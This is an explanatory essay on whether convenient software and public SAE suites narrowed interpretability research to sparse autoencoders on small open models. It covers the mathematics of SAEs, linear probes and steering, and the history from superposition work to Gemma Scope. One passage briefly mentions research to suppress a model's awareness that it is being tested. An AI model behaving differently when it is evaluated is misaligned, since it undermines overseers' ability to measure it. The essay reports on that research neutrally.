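# Did convenient tools narrow interpretability research to sparse autoencoders on small open models?

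## Sparse autoencoders, linear probes and the streetlight charge

Interpretability research tries to explain what a neural network computes. Between 2023 and 2025, much of the research on language models, the networks behind chatbots, relied on one technique, the sparse autoencoder (SAE). An SAE is a small second network that rewrites the model's internal numbers as a sum of a few patterns from a large learned set. People can often recognise what a pattern stands for, such as a landmark or a particular language. Much of this work looked at one place inside a few small models whose weights anyone can download. Critics object that researchers looked there because the software and trained SAEs were already available, like a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because he can see the ground there.

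Whether the objection holds depends partly on what an SAE extracts from a model and what a simpler method would have extracted from the same place.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the standard kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector of $d$ numbers for each token position. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI that researchers still use because it is tiny, $d$ is 768. The vector starts out as an embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up for the token. Each layer then adds to it twice. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

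$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

leaving out some rescaling that does not matter here. Since every step is an addition, the vector after layer $\ell$ equals the embedding plus everything that the attention and MLP layers have added so far. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream.

Attention layers move information between token positions. Each has several attention heads working in parallel. For each position, a head scores that position and every earlier one, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and adds a weighted mix of information from those positions. For example, at the word "it", a head can copy in information about the noun that "it" refers to. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position alone. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a much longer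 vector, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to $d$ numbers. The model seems to retrieve stored facts largely in its MLPs.

A researcher who wants to read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, must choose where to read them, usually the residual stream after some layer or the output of that layer's attention or MLP. The residual stream after layer 6 is the sum of thirteen contributions (the embedding, six attention outputs and six MLP outputs), so it includes nearly everything the model has computed about that position so far. But if that sum contains the information that the text is in French, the researcher can't tell from the reading alone which layer put it there, or how.

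### What a sparse autoencoder does

The $d$ numbers mostly have no meaning of their own. No operation on the residual stream singles out individual coordinates, so there is little reason to expect any one of them to stand for a concept. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds instead to a direction in the $d$-dimensional space: the projection of $h$ on that direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding the direction to $h$ makes the model behave as if the concept were more strongly present. Under the superposition hypothesis, models also encode more concepts than they have dimensions. At most $d$ directions can be exactly perpendicular, but far more can be nearly so, and the interference between them stays tolerable if only a few are in use at a time. Barez and colleagues treat both hypotheses as useful approximations with known counterexamples,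 which seems right.

If the hypotheses hold well enough, an activation vector is a sum of a few directions from a long list, and the analyst's problem is to recover the list. An SAE attempts this with an encoder and a decoder:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

Here $h$ has $d$ entries and $z$ has $m$, with $m$ several times larger than $d$. The activation function $\sigma$ is ReLU in the simplest version. Each entry of $z$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction in activation space. (Many papers say "feature" for a latent. They also say it for whatever the model itself represents, and the two need not coincide.) The vector $\hat h$ is the reconstruction, and $h - \hat h$, the part that the SAE fails to reproduce, is the reconstruction error. Training runs a large corpus through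 the model, collects activations at one site, and adjusts the SAE's weights to make the following loss small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared length of the error. The second, the sparsity term, is $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations, and it pushes most of them to zero. Penalising the number of active latents would be more direct, but that number changes in jumps, so it gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The decoder's columns usually have a fixed length of one. Otherwise training could halve every activation and double every column, which would halve the penalty and leave $\hat h$ unchanged without switching off any latents.

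For example, let $d = 3$ and $m = 5$, set the biases to zero, let the encoder use the same five directions as the decoder, and take $h = (1, 2, 2)$.

| Latent | Direction | Inner product with $h$ | Activation after ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | (−1, 0, 0) | −1.0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0, −0.6, −0.8) | −2.8 | 0 |
| 5 | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | −0.4 | 0 |

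Two latents are active. The reconstruction is $2.2 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 2.0 \times (0, 0, 1) = (1.32, 1.76, 2)$ and the error is $(-0.32, 0.24, 0)$. The error's squared length is 0.16, against 9 for $h$, so the SAE accounts for about 98% of the vector by this measure. The error points exactly opposite to latent 5's direction, but latent 5 cannot supply it because activations cannot be negative. The same dictionary could reproduce $h$ exactly with activations of 2.5, 2.0 and 0.5 on latents 1, 2 and 3. But this encoder scores each direction separately, and latent 3 stays at zero because its inner product is negative.

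In a real model, the leftover might be noise or something the model relies on, and researchers can't tell which from the length of the error. They therefore also replace $h$ with $\hat h$ in the model and measure how much worse its predictions get.

The toy case also shows a side effect of the sparsity term. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the loss is $0.16 + 0.42 = 0.58$. Lowering both activations by 0.05 raises the squared error to 0.165 but reduces the penalty to 0.41, for a total of 0.575. So training favours activations that understate how much of a pattern is present. Later SAEs avoid this by changing $\sigma$. A Top-k SAE keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and passes any value above it unchanged.

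Training a sparse autoencoder produces a numbered list of latents without names. To find out what a latent stands for, someone has to read the passages on which it is most active, or have another language model read them and write a label. Well-known examples, such as the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in one of its models, were identified this way.

### Linear probes and steering

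A linear probe starts from the other end. The researcher picks a property first, say whether a statement is false, and collects activations $h$ with a label for each, 1 if the property is present and 0 if not. The probe is

$$p = s(w \cdot h + b),$$

where $s$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training chooses the direction $w$ and the offset $b$ so that $p$ agrees with the labels. With $h = (1, 2, 2)$ as before, $w = (0, 1, 1)$ and $b = -3$, the score is 1 and $p$ is about 0.73. This probe has four numbers to learn, and the toy SAE has 38. In real models the gap is enormous, although the SAE's cost buys thousands of directions and the probe's only one.

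Linear probes and SAEs both yield directions in the same activation space, but a probe is trained on labels for a chosen property, while an SAE is trained without labels, only to reconstruct activations from a few latents. An SAE can therefore find properties that nobody thought to label, which a probe cannot, but there is no guarantee that any of its latents will match the property a researcher cares about. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (2025) uses this distinction to separate SAEs' good results from their bad ones, arguing that they are weaker for acting on known concepts but strong for finding unknown ones. Barez and colleagues likewise recommend probes and other supervised methods once the concepts of interest are fixed.

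Neither method by itself shows that the model uses the direction it yields. A probe can pick up information that is present in $h$ and plays no part in the output, and a latent can be an artefact of the SAE's training. The usual check is to intervene. Steering replaces $h$ with

$$h + \alpha v$$

while the model runs, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ a strength, negative if the aim is to suppress something. With latent 2's direction and $\alpha = 3$, the toy vector becomes $(1, 2, 5)$. If the text then drifts towards the supposed topic, that is evidence that the direction matters to the model's behaviour. The vector $v$ can be a column of an SAE's decoder or a probe's $w$. It can also be much cheaper than either: run the model on two prompts that differ in the relevant respect and subtract one activation vector from the other. That, too, is supervision, with two examples.

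### The parable

O'Toole (2013), in *Joke*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, traced the streetlight joke to the *Boston Herald* of 24 May 1924. In that version, a police officer finds a man on his hands and knees in Copley Square around midnight. The man lost a two-dollar bill on Atlantic Avenue, but he is searching in Copley Square because the light is better there. O'Toole also found a version in a 1932 scouting magazine, in which the searcher is a Mr Snoop, who seems to be sober. By 1945, a joke dictionary had the familiar drunk, policeman and lamppost.

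Social scientists have used the story, under the name of the drunkard's search, as a warning about method since at least 1964. The warning is most forceful when researchers measured something easy instead of what mattered. The 2010 *Discover* article *Why Scientific Studies Are So Often Wrong*, by the journalist David Freedman, describes drugs that doctors gave to heart-attack patients to smooth out irregular heartbeats. The doctors watched heart rhythm, which they could measure at once, and overlooked survival. The heartbeats did become more regular, but in the early 1990s cardiologists realised that the drugs were also killing about 56,000 patients a year.

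In AI safety, critics have often applied the charge to more than a single technique. John Wentworth's post *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024) opens with the streetlight parable and applies it to the whole field. Joseph Bloom, who helped write SAELens, a software library for training SAEs, partly agreed with a commenter who called mainstream safety work "inevitably streetlighting". He thought interpretability researchers could work closer to the hard part of the problem, but also that many newcomers did not understand the problem well enough to notice where streetlighting was happening.

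The joke is a little unfair to researchers, though, because the drunk knows where he dropped his keys, while someone studying a language model usually doesn't know where to look. It is then reasonable to start where the available tools work. Continuing to search there becomes a mistake when there is good reason to think the answer lies elsewhere, or when the search has long since stopped producing results.

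### Three claims inside the charge

Applied to SAEs, the streetlight charge bundles together three claims:

1. The work was concentrated. A large share of interpretability research used SAEs, mostly at one site, on a few small open models.
2. Convenient tools caused the concentration. Without the shared software and the ready-trained SAEs, researchers would have spread out more.
3. The concentration was costly. SAEs did worse than simpler methods at the jobs people gave them, or more important questions went unstudied.

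The charge depends on all three, and each requires different evidence. Counting papers by method, model and site can show whether the work was concentrated, but not why. Barez and colleagues write that SAEs have been studied most on the middle layers of the residual stream, and that attention outputs are the least studied of the three sites. The availability of ready-made SAEs could explain that pattern, but so could a purely technical reason. An SAE only reconstructs a single vector, so it does not capture the nonlinear function that turns an MLP's input into its output. Researchers who want to study that step use a different network, the transcoder. Some of the SAE work would therefore have focused on the residual stream even if all the software had been equally good.

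To show that tools caused the narrowing, we need to know whether work on a model increased after someone released SAEs for it. We also need to know whether laboratories that write their own code and have their own large models chose differently from students who use public libraries such as TransformerLens. If the laboratories made the same choice, a shared idea or the example of a famous result explains it at least as well as the software does.

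Evidence that SAEs underperformed is easy to misread as evidence about why researchers chose them. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had deprioritised SAE research earlier that year, describes an attempt to suppress a model's awareness that it was being tested. The best method was a steering vector made from one pair of contrasting prompts. This result supports the claim that the focus on SAEs did harm, at least for that task, but it doesn't show that researchers chose SAEs because the software was convenient. They may have believed the theory behind SAEs or followed a prestigious laboratory. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, recalls the mood of its SAE work in the first half of 2024 as "well, we have this technique". He is admitting that the team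 started from a method and looked for a use, which is a real fault. But the team was attached to a technique rather than to convenient software, since it could train its own SAEs and hardly depended on a public library.

The inference also fails in the other direction, because tools can concentrate a field's research on one subject without harming the field. Many geneticists chose to study the fruit fly partly because it is cheap to breed, and few people consider that a mistake. If SAEs had beaten every simpler method on questions that mattered, the tools that made them convenient would look like good infrastructure.

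The claim that this narrowing harmed research has two parts. One is that SAEs perform worse than alternatives such as linear probes, and the other is that the field neglected important questions, such as how models reason over long tasks. Either could be true without the other. Probes are designed to detect properties chosen in advance, using labeled training data, so a probe that beats an SAE at this task is much weaker evidence about how useful SAEs are for exploration. But counting any interpretable latent as a success is too lenient a test of exploration, because researchers will nearly always find one. Finding a latent for Arabic text is a weaker result than making progress on a practically important problem chosen beforehand.

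## The case that convenient tools narrowed the research

Bloom once told readers of the LessWrong forum not to be put off a topic just because he and several others were already working on it. He wrote that it was "fairly easy to get going on these projects using my library and neuronpedia", meaning SAELens and a website that displays the latents of sparse autoencoders. Critics who make the streetlight charge see this ease as a problem, because they think it leads researchers to choose topics that are convenient to study.

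### An afternoon's work in late 2024

By late 2024, someone with a laptop could get from a sentence of text to a labelled latent in three steps, using a notebook in Colab, Google's browser-based service for running code on its machines.

The first step was to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Ordinary software for running a language model returns the output and discards most of these numbers. To keep them, a programmer has to attach small pieces of code, called hooks, at the right points, and model families arrange and name their parts differently. After a hackathon in spring 2023, boristhebrave (2023) complained in *nice hooks* of "how bad the tooling is in this area" and published a library to make hooks easier to use.

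TransformerLens, which Nanda wrote and first released as EasyTransformer, removed most of this labour for the models it supported. It runs them all through one shared implementation, so, according to its *Getting Started* guide, a user can repeat an analysis on another model by changing the model's name. By June 2024 it supported more than 50 models, and a user could read any of the usual sites at any layer. Nanda and Bloom (2022), in *TransformerLens*, told newcomers that many important open problems "can be solved with a small model in a Colab notebook".

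The second step was to load an SAE that someone else had trained. Bloom trained SAEs on the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small, and reported in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* that the time he needed to get a satisfactory one had fallen from 20 hours to 3. *SAELens* (Bloom and Chanin, 2024), the documentation for their library, used one of these SAEs as its loading example. The library also let people train new SAEs at a site of their choice, but the early instructions in *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* confirmed compatibility only for models on TransformerLens's list, so a model missing from TransformerLens had no confirmed support in SAELens either.

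The third step was to find out what an active latent represented. Johnny Lin had started Neuronpedia in summer 2023 as a reference work on the neurons of GPT-2 small. According to *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025), it was for a while a game whose players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons. In early 2024 Lin closed the game and, on Bloom's advice, turned the site into a service for researchers. Its dashboards show the passages on which a latent is most active, with a box for trying new text and often a label written by a language model. *Announcing Neuronpedia* (Lin and Bloom, 2024) reported that the site held over 600,000 dashboards and offered SAEs for the residual stream and attention outputs of GPT-2 small. A year later the site covered 11 models and more than 60 million latents and other concepts.

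A typical example is Neuronpedia's page for *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, an SAE with 16,384 latents at layer 12 of a small Google model. According to the page, substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the original activations raises the model's prediction loss from 2.94 to 3.05. A newcomer who used this SAE did not have to train one or worry about whether the training had gone badly.

The software limits have since loosened, but too late to affect what people chose in 2024. Version 3.0 of TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models, and SAEs from the 2026 version of SAELens run on any model written in PyTorch, the standard programming framework.

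### Gemma Scope

The SAE on that page belongs to Gemma Scope, which supplies the charge with its best single exhibit. Before it, as Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, observed, work on more modern models had normally used the residual stream at one layer. Some of the best-known SAEs were also for proprietary models that outsiders could not open. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind released a suite for its open Gemma 2 family:

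| Gemma 2 model | Attention and MLP outputs | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| 2B, 26 layers | All layers, at widths of 16,384 and 65,536 latents | The same, plus four more widths at layer 12 and about a million latents at layers 5, 12 and 19 |
| 9B, 42 layers | All layers, at widths of 16,384 and 131,072 | The same, plus four more widths at layer 20 and about a million latents at layers 9, 20 and 31 |
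| 9B, instruction-tuned | None | Layers 9, 20 and 31, at widths of 16,384 and 131,072 |
| 27B, 46 layers | None | Layers 10, 22 and 34, at a width of 131,072 |

(2B means roughly two billion parameters. An instruction-tuned model has had further training to follow a user's requests.)

The main release has more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. For each combination of model, layer, site and width, the team trained several versions that differ in sparsity, which brings the total above 2,000. The team trained each SAE on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The release also includes transcoders for the 2B model's MLPs.

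Building Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) took more than 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3. According to the announcement, that was about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, and the 20 pebibytes of stored activations were comparable to a million copies of English Wikipedia.

The table does not quite support the usual charge. At the two standard widths, the 2B and 9B base models together got 136 SAEs for each of the three sites, so a shortage of SAEs for attention or MLP outputs cannot explain why anyone studying those models after July 2024 stayed with the residual stream. A shortage might explain the choice for the 27B or the instruction-tuned model, for which only residual-stream SAEs were available to download.

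For the smaller models, the remaining argument is that defaults influence what researchers use. Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-res* page on Hugging Face, the site where most open models are stored, gives a few lines of SAELens code that load a residual-stream SAE. The code selects a "canonical" version, the one whose average number of active latents is closest to 100, so the user doesn't have to choose a sparsity level. SAELens's own loading example used to load an SAE for the residual stream of GPT-2 small, and now loads one for the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B. Defaults like these have little influence on an expert, but probably more on a student who has never used an SAE.

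The evidence is more direct for the choice of model, because Google DeepMind openly hoped to make Gemma 2 "the best model family for open mechanistic interpretability research". Lieberum and colleagues also listed 25 open problems that the suite might help with. Four concern practical tasks such as detecting jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards), and for these they asked for fair baselines, which critics later demanded too. But thirteen are about understanding SAEs, testing whether they mislead, and improving them, so a newcomer who worked through the list would mostly have studied SAEs themselves.

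### What a question costs

The charge is that convenient tools narrowed the research by making some questions easier to study than others. A researcher who wonders which latents in the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B respond to false statements can collect statements and read dashboards in a day. Answering the same question for the attention outputs of the instruction-tuned 27B model would take more work, though it may be the more interesting case because people talk to instruction-tuned models.

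The researcher must first extract the activations, writing her own hooks if her library doesn't support the model, and then train an SAE. Lieberum and colleagues report that activations for 8 billion tokens, from a single site and layer of the 9B model, fill about 100 tebibytes of disk. She can avoid storing them by running the model again for each SAE. At the speed they measured, training one SAE with 131,072 latents takes about a day on eight of Google's TPU chips, and she'll want to train several to choose a sparsity.

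A researcher who wants dashboards for her SAEs can make them herself or ask Neuronpedia. In 2024 Bloom guessed that hosting an outsider's SAEs would take one or two weeks, or possibly only days if they closely resembled those already on the site. He listed an unfamiliar model as one cause of delay.

A negative result is hard to interpret when a researcher has trained her own SAE. If no latent responds to false statements, the model may not represent falsehood in that way, or her SAE may be poor. Lieberum and colleagues wrote that researchers had not agreed on a reliable measure of an SAE's quality. A public suite does not solve that problem, but everyone who uses it has the same SAEs, and readers have some experience of how good they are.

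Deadlines magnify the difference. Suppose someone on a fellowship has ten weeks, a supported question takes one week and an unsupported question five, and one question in five leads to something worth publishing. The chance of at least one publishable result is

$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89 \quad\text{with ten supported questions,}\qquad 1 - 0.8^{2} = 0.36 \quad\text{with two unsupported ones.}$$

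The harder questions would each need a success rate of about 67% to be as safe. Given fifty weeks, the fellow could try ten of them and also reach 0.89. These numbers are invented, but they show why short fellowships, course projects and workshop deadlines would favour supported questions even if everybody involved had excellent judgement. The calculation leaves out how much an answer matters unless the fellow includes it.

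The training programmes were also closely connected to the tools. Bloom took ARENA, a course in technical skills for AI safety, and then joined MATS, a mentored research fellowship. In their announcement, Lin and Bloom recommended both to anyone who wanted to learn to work on SAEs.

Builders of public suites also saw cost as a barrier. *Gemma Scope* opens by saying that the cost of a comprehensive suite limits SAE research outside industry. *Llama Scope* followed in October 2024 with 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, partly to save others from training their own. Each release made research cheaper only for the model it covered.

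### The price of a suite and the price of a probe

Christopher Potts, a Stanford linguist and a co-author of AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs did worse than simple methods, has estimated what it would cost to train Gemma Scope again. He takes 20% of GPT-3's training computation, which was $3.14 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations. He assumes chips similar to Google's TPU v5e, with a peak of $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, running at half their peak:

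$$\frac{0.2 \times 3.14 \times 10^{23}}{10^{14}} \approx 6.3 \times 10^{8}\ \text{seconds} \approx 175{,}000\ \text{chip-hours}.$$

At rental prices of 1.20 to 2.00 dollars an hour, the bill comes to between 210,000 and 350,000 dollars.

The assumption that the chips ran at half their peak speed looks fair, since Lieberum and colleagues reached 50.8% in one example, though on older chips. Other choices make the estimate low. Potts notes that he assumes 16-bit arithmetic, while the team trained in slower 32-bit arithmetic. He also leaves out running Gemma to produce the activations and storing them.

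A linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B has 2,305 learned parameters. If a researcher has 1,000 labelled texts of 100 tokens each, running the model on them takes about $2 \times 2.6 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{5} = 5.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations, at roughly two operations per model parameter per token. That takes five seconds on one of Potts's chips and costs a fraction of a cent. A laptop can then fit the probe in seconds. Writing and labelling the texts accounts for nearly all the expense.

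Potts concludes that one could train thousands or even millions of small supervised models for less than the cost of one large SAE, and that this undermines the case for SAEs as a means of free exploration. The comparison is a little unfair to SAEs, because even the higher cost estimate works out to about a cent for each of more than 30 million latents, which is a reasonable price. But researchers can't pay for only the latent they need, and they can't know before training whether the SAE will include it.

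SAEs are the most expensive method in the field to develop, but the researchers whose choices are in dispute did not have to train their own. Google had already trained the Gemma Scope SAEs and released them for free, so a newcomer could start using one with less effort than it takes to label a thousand sentences. This is the strongest version of the argument from tools, but it explains some choices better than others. Free SAEs are a good reason to work on Gemma 2 instead of a model that has none, but a weaker reason to prefer an SAE to a probe, because TransformerLens supplies the activations for a probe just as readily and the SAE saves perhaps a day of labelling.

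### Where the critics put the blame

On 5 August 2024, five days after the release of Gemma Scope, Potts wrote on Twitter that the rapid convergence on SAEs seemed premature, because no record of empirical success justified neglecting the alternatives. Looking back in 2026, he dates the craze from about 23 May 2024 to 26 March 2025 and says that the field "was identified with SAEs" during those ten months. He recalls often meeting junior researchers who thought SAEs were the only conceivable approach to interpretability and were baffled when he suggested that other methods might suit some jobs better.

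This is one man's recollection, and his own benchmark was on the other side of the argument. But agarriga, who is more sympathetic to SAEs, remembers the same excitement in 2023 and especially 2024. agarriga's essay, *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, calls the later swing against SAEs an overcorrection.

Potts does not blame the tools, however. He says the turning point was Golden Gate Claude, Anthropic's demonstration of steering with a single latent, and that outsiders' negative results had little influence until prominent SAE researchers began to voice doubts themselves. His dates also make Gemma Scope an unlikely cause, since they put the start of the craze ten weeks before its release. SAELens and the new Neuronpedia were already available by then, so they could have added to the enthusiasm, but in his account they did not start it.

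Other critics who use the streetlight metaphor, or similar language, are also making a different point. *EIS XIII* (2024), a critique of Anthropic's May 2024 SAE research, objects to "streetlight demos", meaning hand-picked examples that are shown off and then oversold as progress on safety. Anthropic did that work on its own model, so public software libraries had little to do with it.

Daniel Tan came to SAEs through a hackathon and the training phase of MATS, but his account does little to show that convenience attracted him to them. In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, he describes joining "the nascent SAE bandwagon" and leaving after about six months without much to show for it. He had looked for the circuits behind refusal in Gemma-2b, a small Google model, and found little of interest. A paper on sparse feature circuits, a way of tracing how latents affect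 one another, drew him in by convincing him that researchers would finally be able to understand language models from end to end. His MATS project extended the circuit method with MLP transcoders, which was not the easiest option available. He complains that the field cannot agree on what a feature is and spends too much effort vindicating its methods.

Bloom half-agreed that mainstream safety work was streetlighting, and his view carries some weight because he maintained the tools and had come through the training programmes himself. But the commenter he was answering objected much more broadly to studying present-day language models and looking in them for things that people already understand. Better software for more models would not have answered that objection. Bloom himself worried about newcomers rather than software. Elsewhere on the forum he suggested that far fewer people were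 running SAE experiments than anyone supposed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field was overcrowded.

None of these critics argues that convenient software caused the narrowing. The case for that rests mostly on how few resources some questions required, and on what the toolmakers said they hoped to achieve. Anyone making it also has to explain why the questions that required few resources were about SAEs. Another participant in Bloom's exchange remarked that no topic is under a streetlight until somebody makes the effort to build one. Lieberum and colleagues built their tools because they already thought SAEs were a promising way to find meaningful directions in a model. Lin and Bloom described themselves as "cautiously optimistic" about SAEs, and hoped that if the technique turned out to be bad, Neuronpedia would help people discover that quickly.

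## The case that ideas and leading laboratories set the direction

Researchers had been training SAEs on language models for over a year when Lin and Bloom rebuilt Neuronpedia for SAE research in early 2024. The main alternative to the claim that convenient tools narrowed the field starts from this order of events. It holds that a theory of how models store information made SAEs look like the right instrument, a few striking results from respected laboratories persuaded people that they worked, and the software followed because people wanted to use SAEs.

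### Why superposition called for a sparse dictionary

The theory addressed a practical problem for researchers who had hoped to read a network one neuron at a time. A neuron is a single entry in the long vector inside an MLP, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

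*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, September 2022) proposed superposition as the reason some neurons respond to several concepts: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons. The researchers trained tiny networks to compress a list of made-up features $x$ into a shorter vector $h = Wx$ and then recover the list as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$. With five features and two dimensions, a network trained on features that were always active stored the two most important and dropped the rest. A network trained on features that were usually zero stored more than two, in directions that were not all perpendicular.

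The smallest case can be worked by hand. Take two equally important features and a single dimension, and let them point in opposite directions, so that $h = x_1 - x_2$. The network estimates the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only one is active, the recovery is perfect. If both are, they partly cancel, and each estimate is too low by the smaller of the two values. Suppose each feature is active with probability $p$, independently of the other, and then takes a random value between 0 and 1. The average squared errors are

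$$\frac{p^2}{3}\ \text{ if the features share the dimension,} \qquad \frac{p}{3} - \frac{p^2}{4}\ \text{ if the network stores one and guesses the other's average.}$$

With both features always active, sharing is four times worse. At $p = 0.05$ it is about nineteen times better.

If real models do this, reading single neurons won't reveal much, but the concepts should still be recoverable because only a few are active at once. Barez and colleagues point out that mathematicians and neuroscientists had worked on this kind of recovery for decades, under the names sparse coding and dictionary learning. The hypothesis therefore largely determined the design of sparse autoencoders, which have more latents than dimensions and only a few latents active at a time.

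Superposition was still a hypothesis about real models. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* explains that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition either. If two perpendicular features each lie at 45 degrees to two neurons, both neurons respond to both features even though nothing is in superposition.

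Anthropic's researchers also tried training models without superposition. Bricken and colleagues report that neurons remained polysemantic even when only one could be active at a time. They explain this with a single on-off neuron and four equally likely contexts, A to D, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's next token perfectly but must split its probability among three tokens in the other contexts, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two tokens, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training to reduce the loss therefore favors a neuron that responds to both contexts. After this failure, learning a dictionary for an already trained model looked more promising.

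### From toy data to Claude 3 Sonnet

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge made the proposal in December 2022, in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated fake activations by adding a few directions from a known list, then checked whether an SAE could recover the list. To their "slight surprise" it could, and it still did well when they made its dictionary up to eight times too large.

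The results on a small six-layer language model were unclear. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, when they should have converged on the same ones. The three researchers also warned that extracting features this way might take more compute than training the model had.

None of this looks like a choice made for convenience, because the method was expensive and unproven, and Conjecture's code was proprietary. Other people released open code in June 2023, with *[Replication] Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. By mid-July, before SAELens or any public suite of trained SAEs existed, seven follow-up posts about SAEs had linked to the original report. Sharkey later guessed that the report had brought progress forward by 0.1 to 4 months. If he is right, someone else would soon have had the same idea, as one would expect if the theory led so clearly to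 the method.

Two papers followed in autumn 2023. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, in a project that Sharkey supervised, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia, a family of small open models. They scored each latent automatically by having a language model describe it and then use the description to predict when it would be active. The latents scored higher than neurons and than directions found by other methods of decomposing activations. With the latents, the team could also identify what caused a particular behaviour more precisely than with earlier decompositions.

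The interventions have been stronger evidence than the scores. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that common measures of SAE quality are broadly similar for trained transformers and transformers with random weights. A good score therefore doesn't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

In Anthropic's October 2023 paper, Bricken and colleagues studied the 512 MLP neurons of a one-layer transformer, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents. One latent responds to Arabic script, which accounts for 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. No single neuron picks out Arabic script in this way. Removing the latent made the model worse at predicting Arabic. They also found a closely matching latent (a correlation of 0.91) in a second transformer trained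 from a different random start.

This is good evidence that SAEs can beat neurons, but it doesn't show whether they beat a linear probe. A probe would have been easy to train here because Arabic characters occupy known Unicode ranges and can be labelled automatically. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that they had picked examples that were easy to analyse and had not found a satisfactory measure of whether an SAE was working.

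They also gave two reasons for using an SAE instead of a stronger dictionary-learning algorithm. The first was a matter of principle, that a stronger algorithm might recover features the model itself cannot access. The second was that SAEs scale easily to very large datasets, which is a kind of convenience but has nothing to do with public software.

The remaining worry was whether SAEs would scale to large models. On 21 May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) reported SAEs with up to 34 million latents for the middle of the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. Many of the latents represented abstract concepts, and some concerned sycophancy. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) wrote of "big advances" in the field.

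### Golden Gate Claude

Two days later, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of Claude with the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. This was the steering described earlier, done through the SAE. Anthropic encoded the residual stream, raised one latent, decoded the result, and put it back into the model. Claude then brought up the bridge whatever people asked about.

The demonstration was unusually effective, and Potts considers it the turning point for the field. But Potts objects that Anthropic had not compared it with a simple prompt or with the best rival steering methods. Such a prompt could be a single sentence telling the model to mention the bridge in every reply. Without those comparisons, the demonstration showed that the latent influenced the model as expected, but not that an SAE was a good way to get the effect.

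Potts accepts that a strong enough theory could justify a large investment before there is much evidence, but he doesn't think the theory behind SAEs was strong enough. Even if an SAE reconstructs activations perfectly at a fixed level of sparsity, other dictionaries may do so equally well, and training doesn't identify the one the model uses. He concludes that a rational field would have divided its effort among several approaches. He thinks it didn't because, without agreed benchmarks, attention goes to groups that are already famous, and Anthropic's ideas get attention whatever happens.

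Anthropic's team was large enough that it could plausibly have set the field's direction even without giving other researchers software. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* estimated in April 2024 that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch that tries to work out a network's internal mechanisms, and that 17 of them, about a third, were at Anthropic.

Potts judges the evidence a little too harshly, though. The same update includes an experiment by Jack Lindsey, who removed or doubled the activations of individual latents in a four-layer model and compared the damage with that from other changes of the same size. Changing the latents did more damage, which suggests that the SAE had found directions that matter to the model's computation. Lindsey called the results preliminary. The team also doesn't seem to have mistaken its theory for an established fact.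 In another note, Tom Henighan compared superposition to caloric, the imaginary fluid that physicists once used to explain heat. He thought the hypothesis might well be false but could still be useful, as caloric was to Carnot when he worked out the theory of engines.

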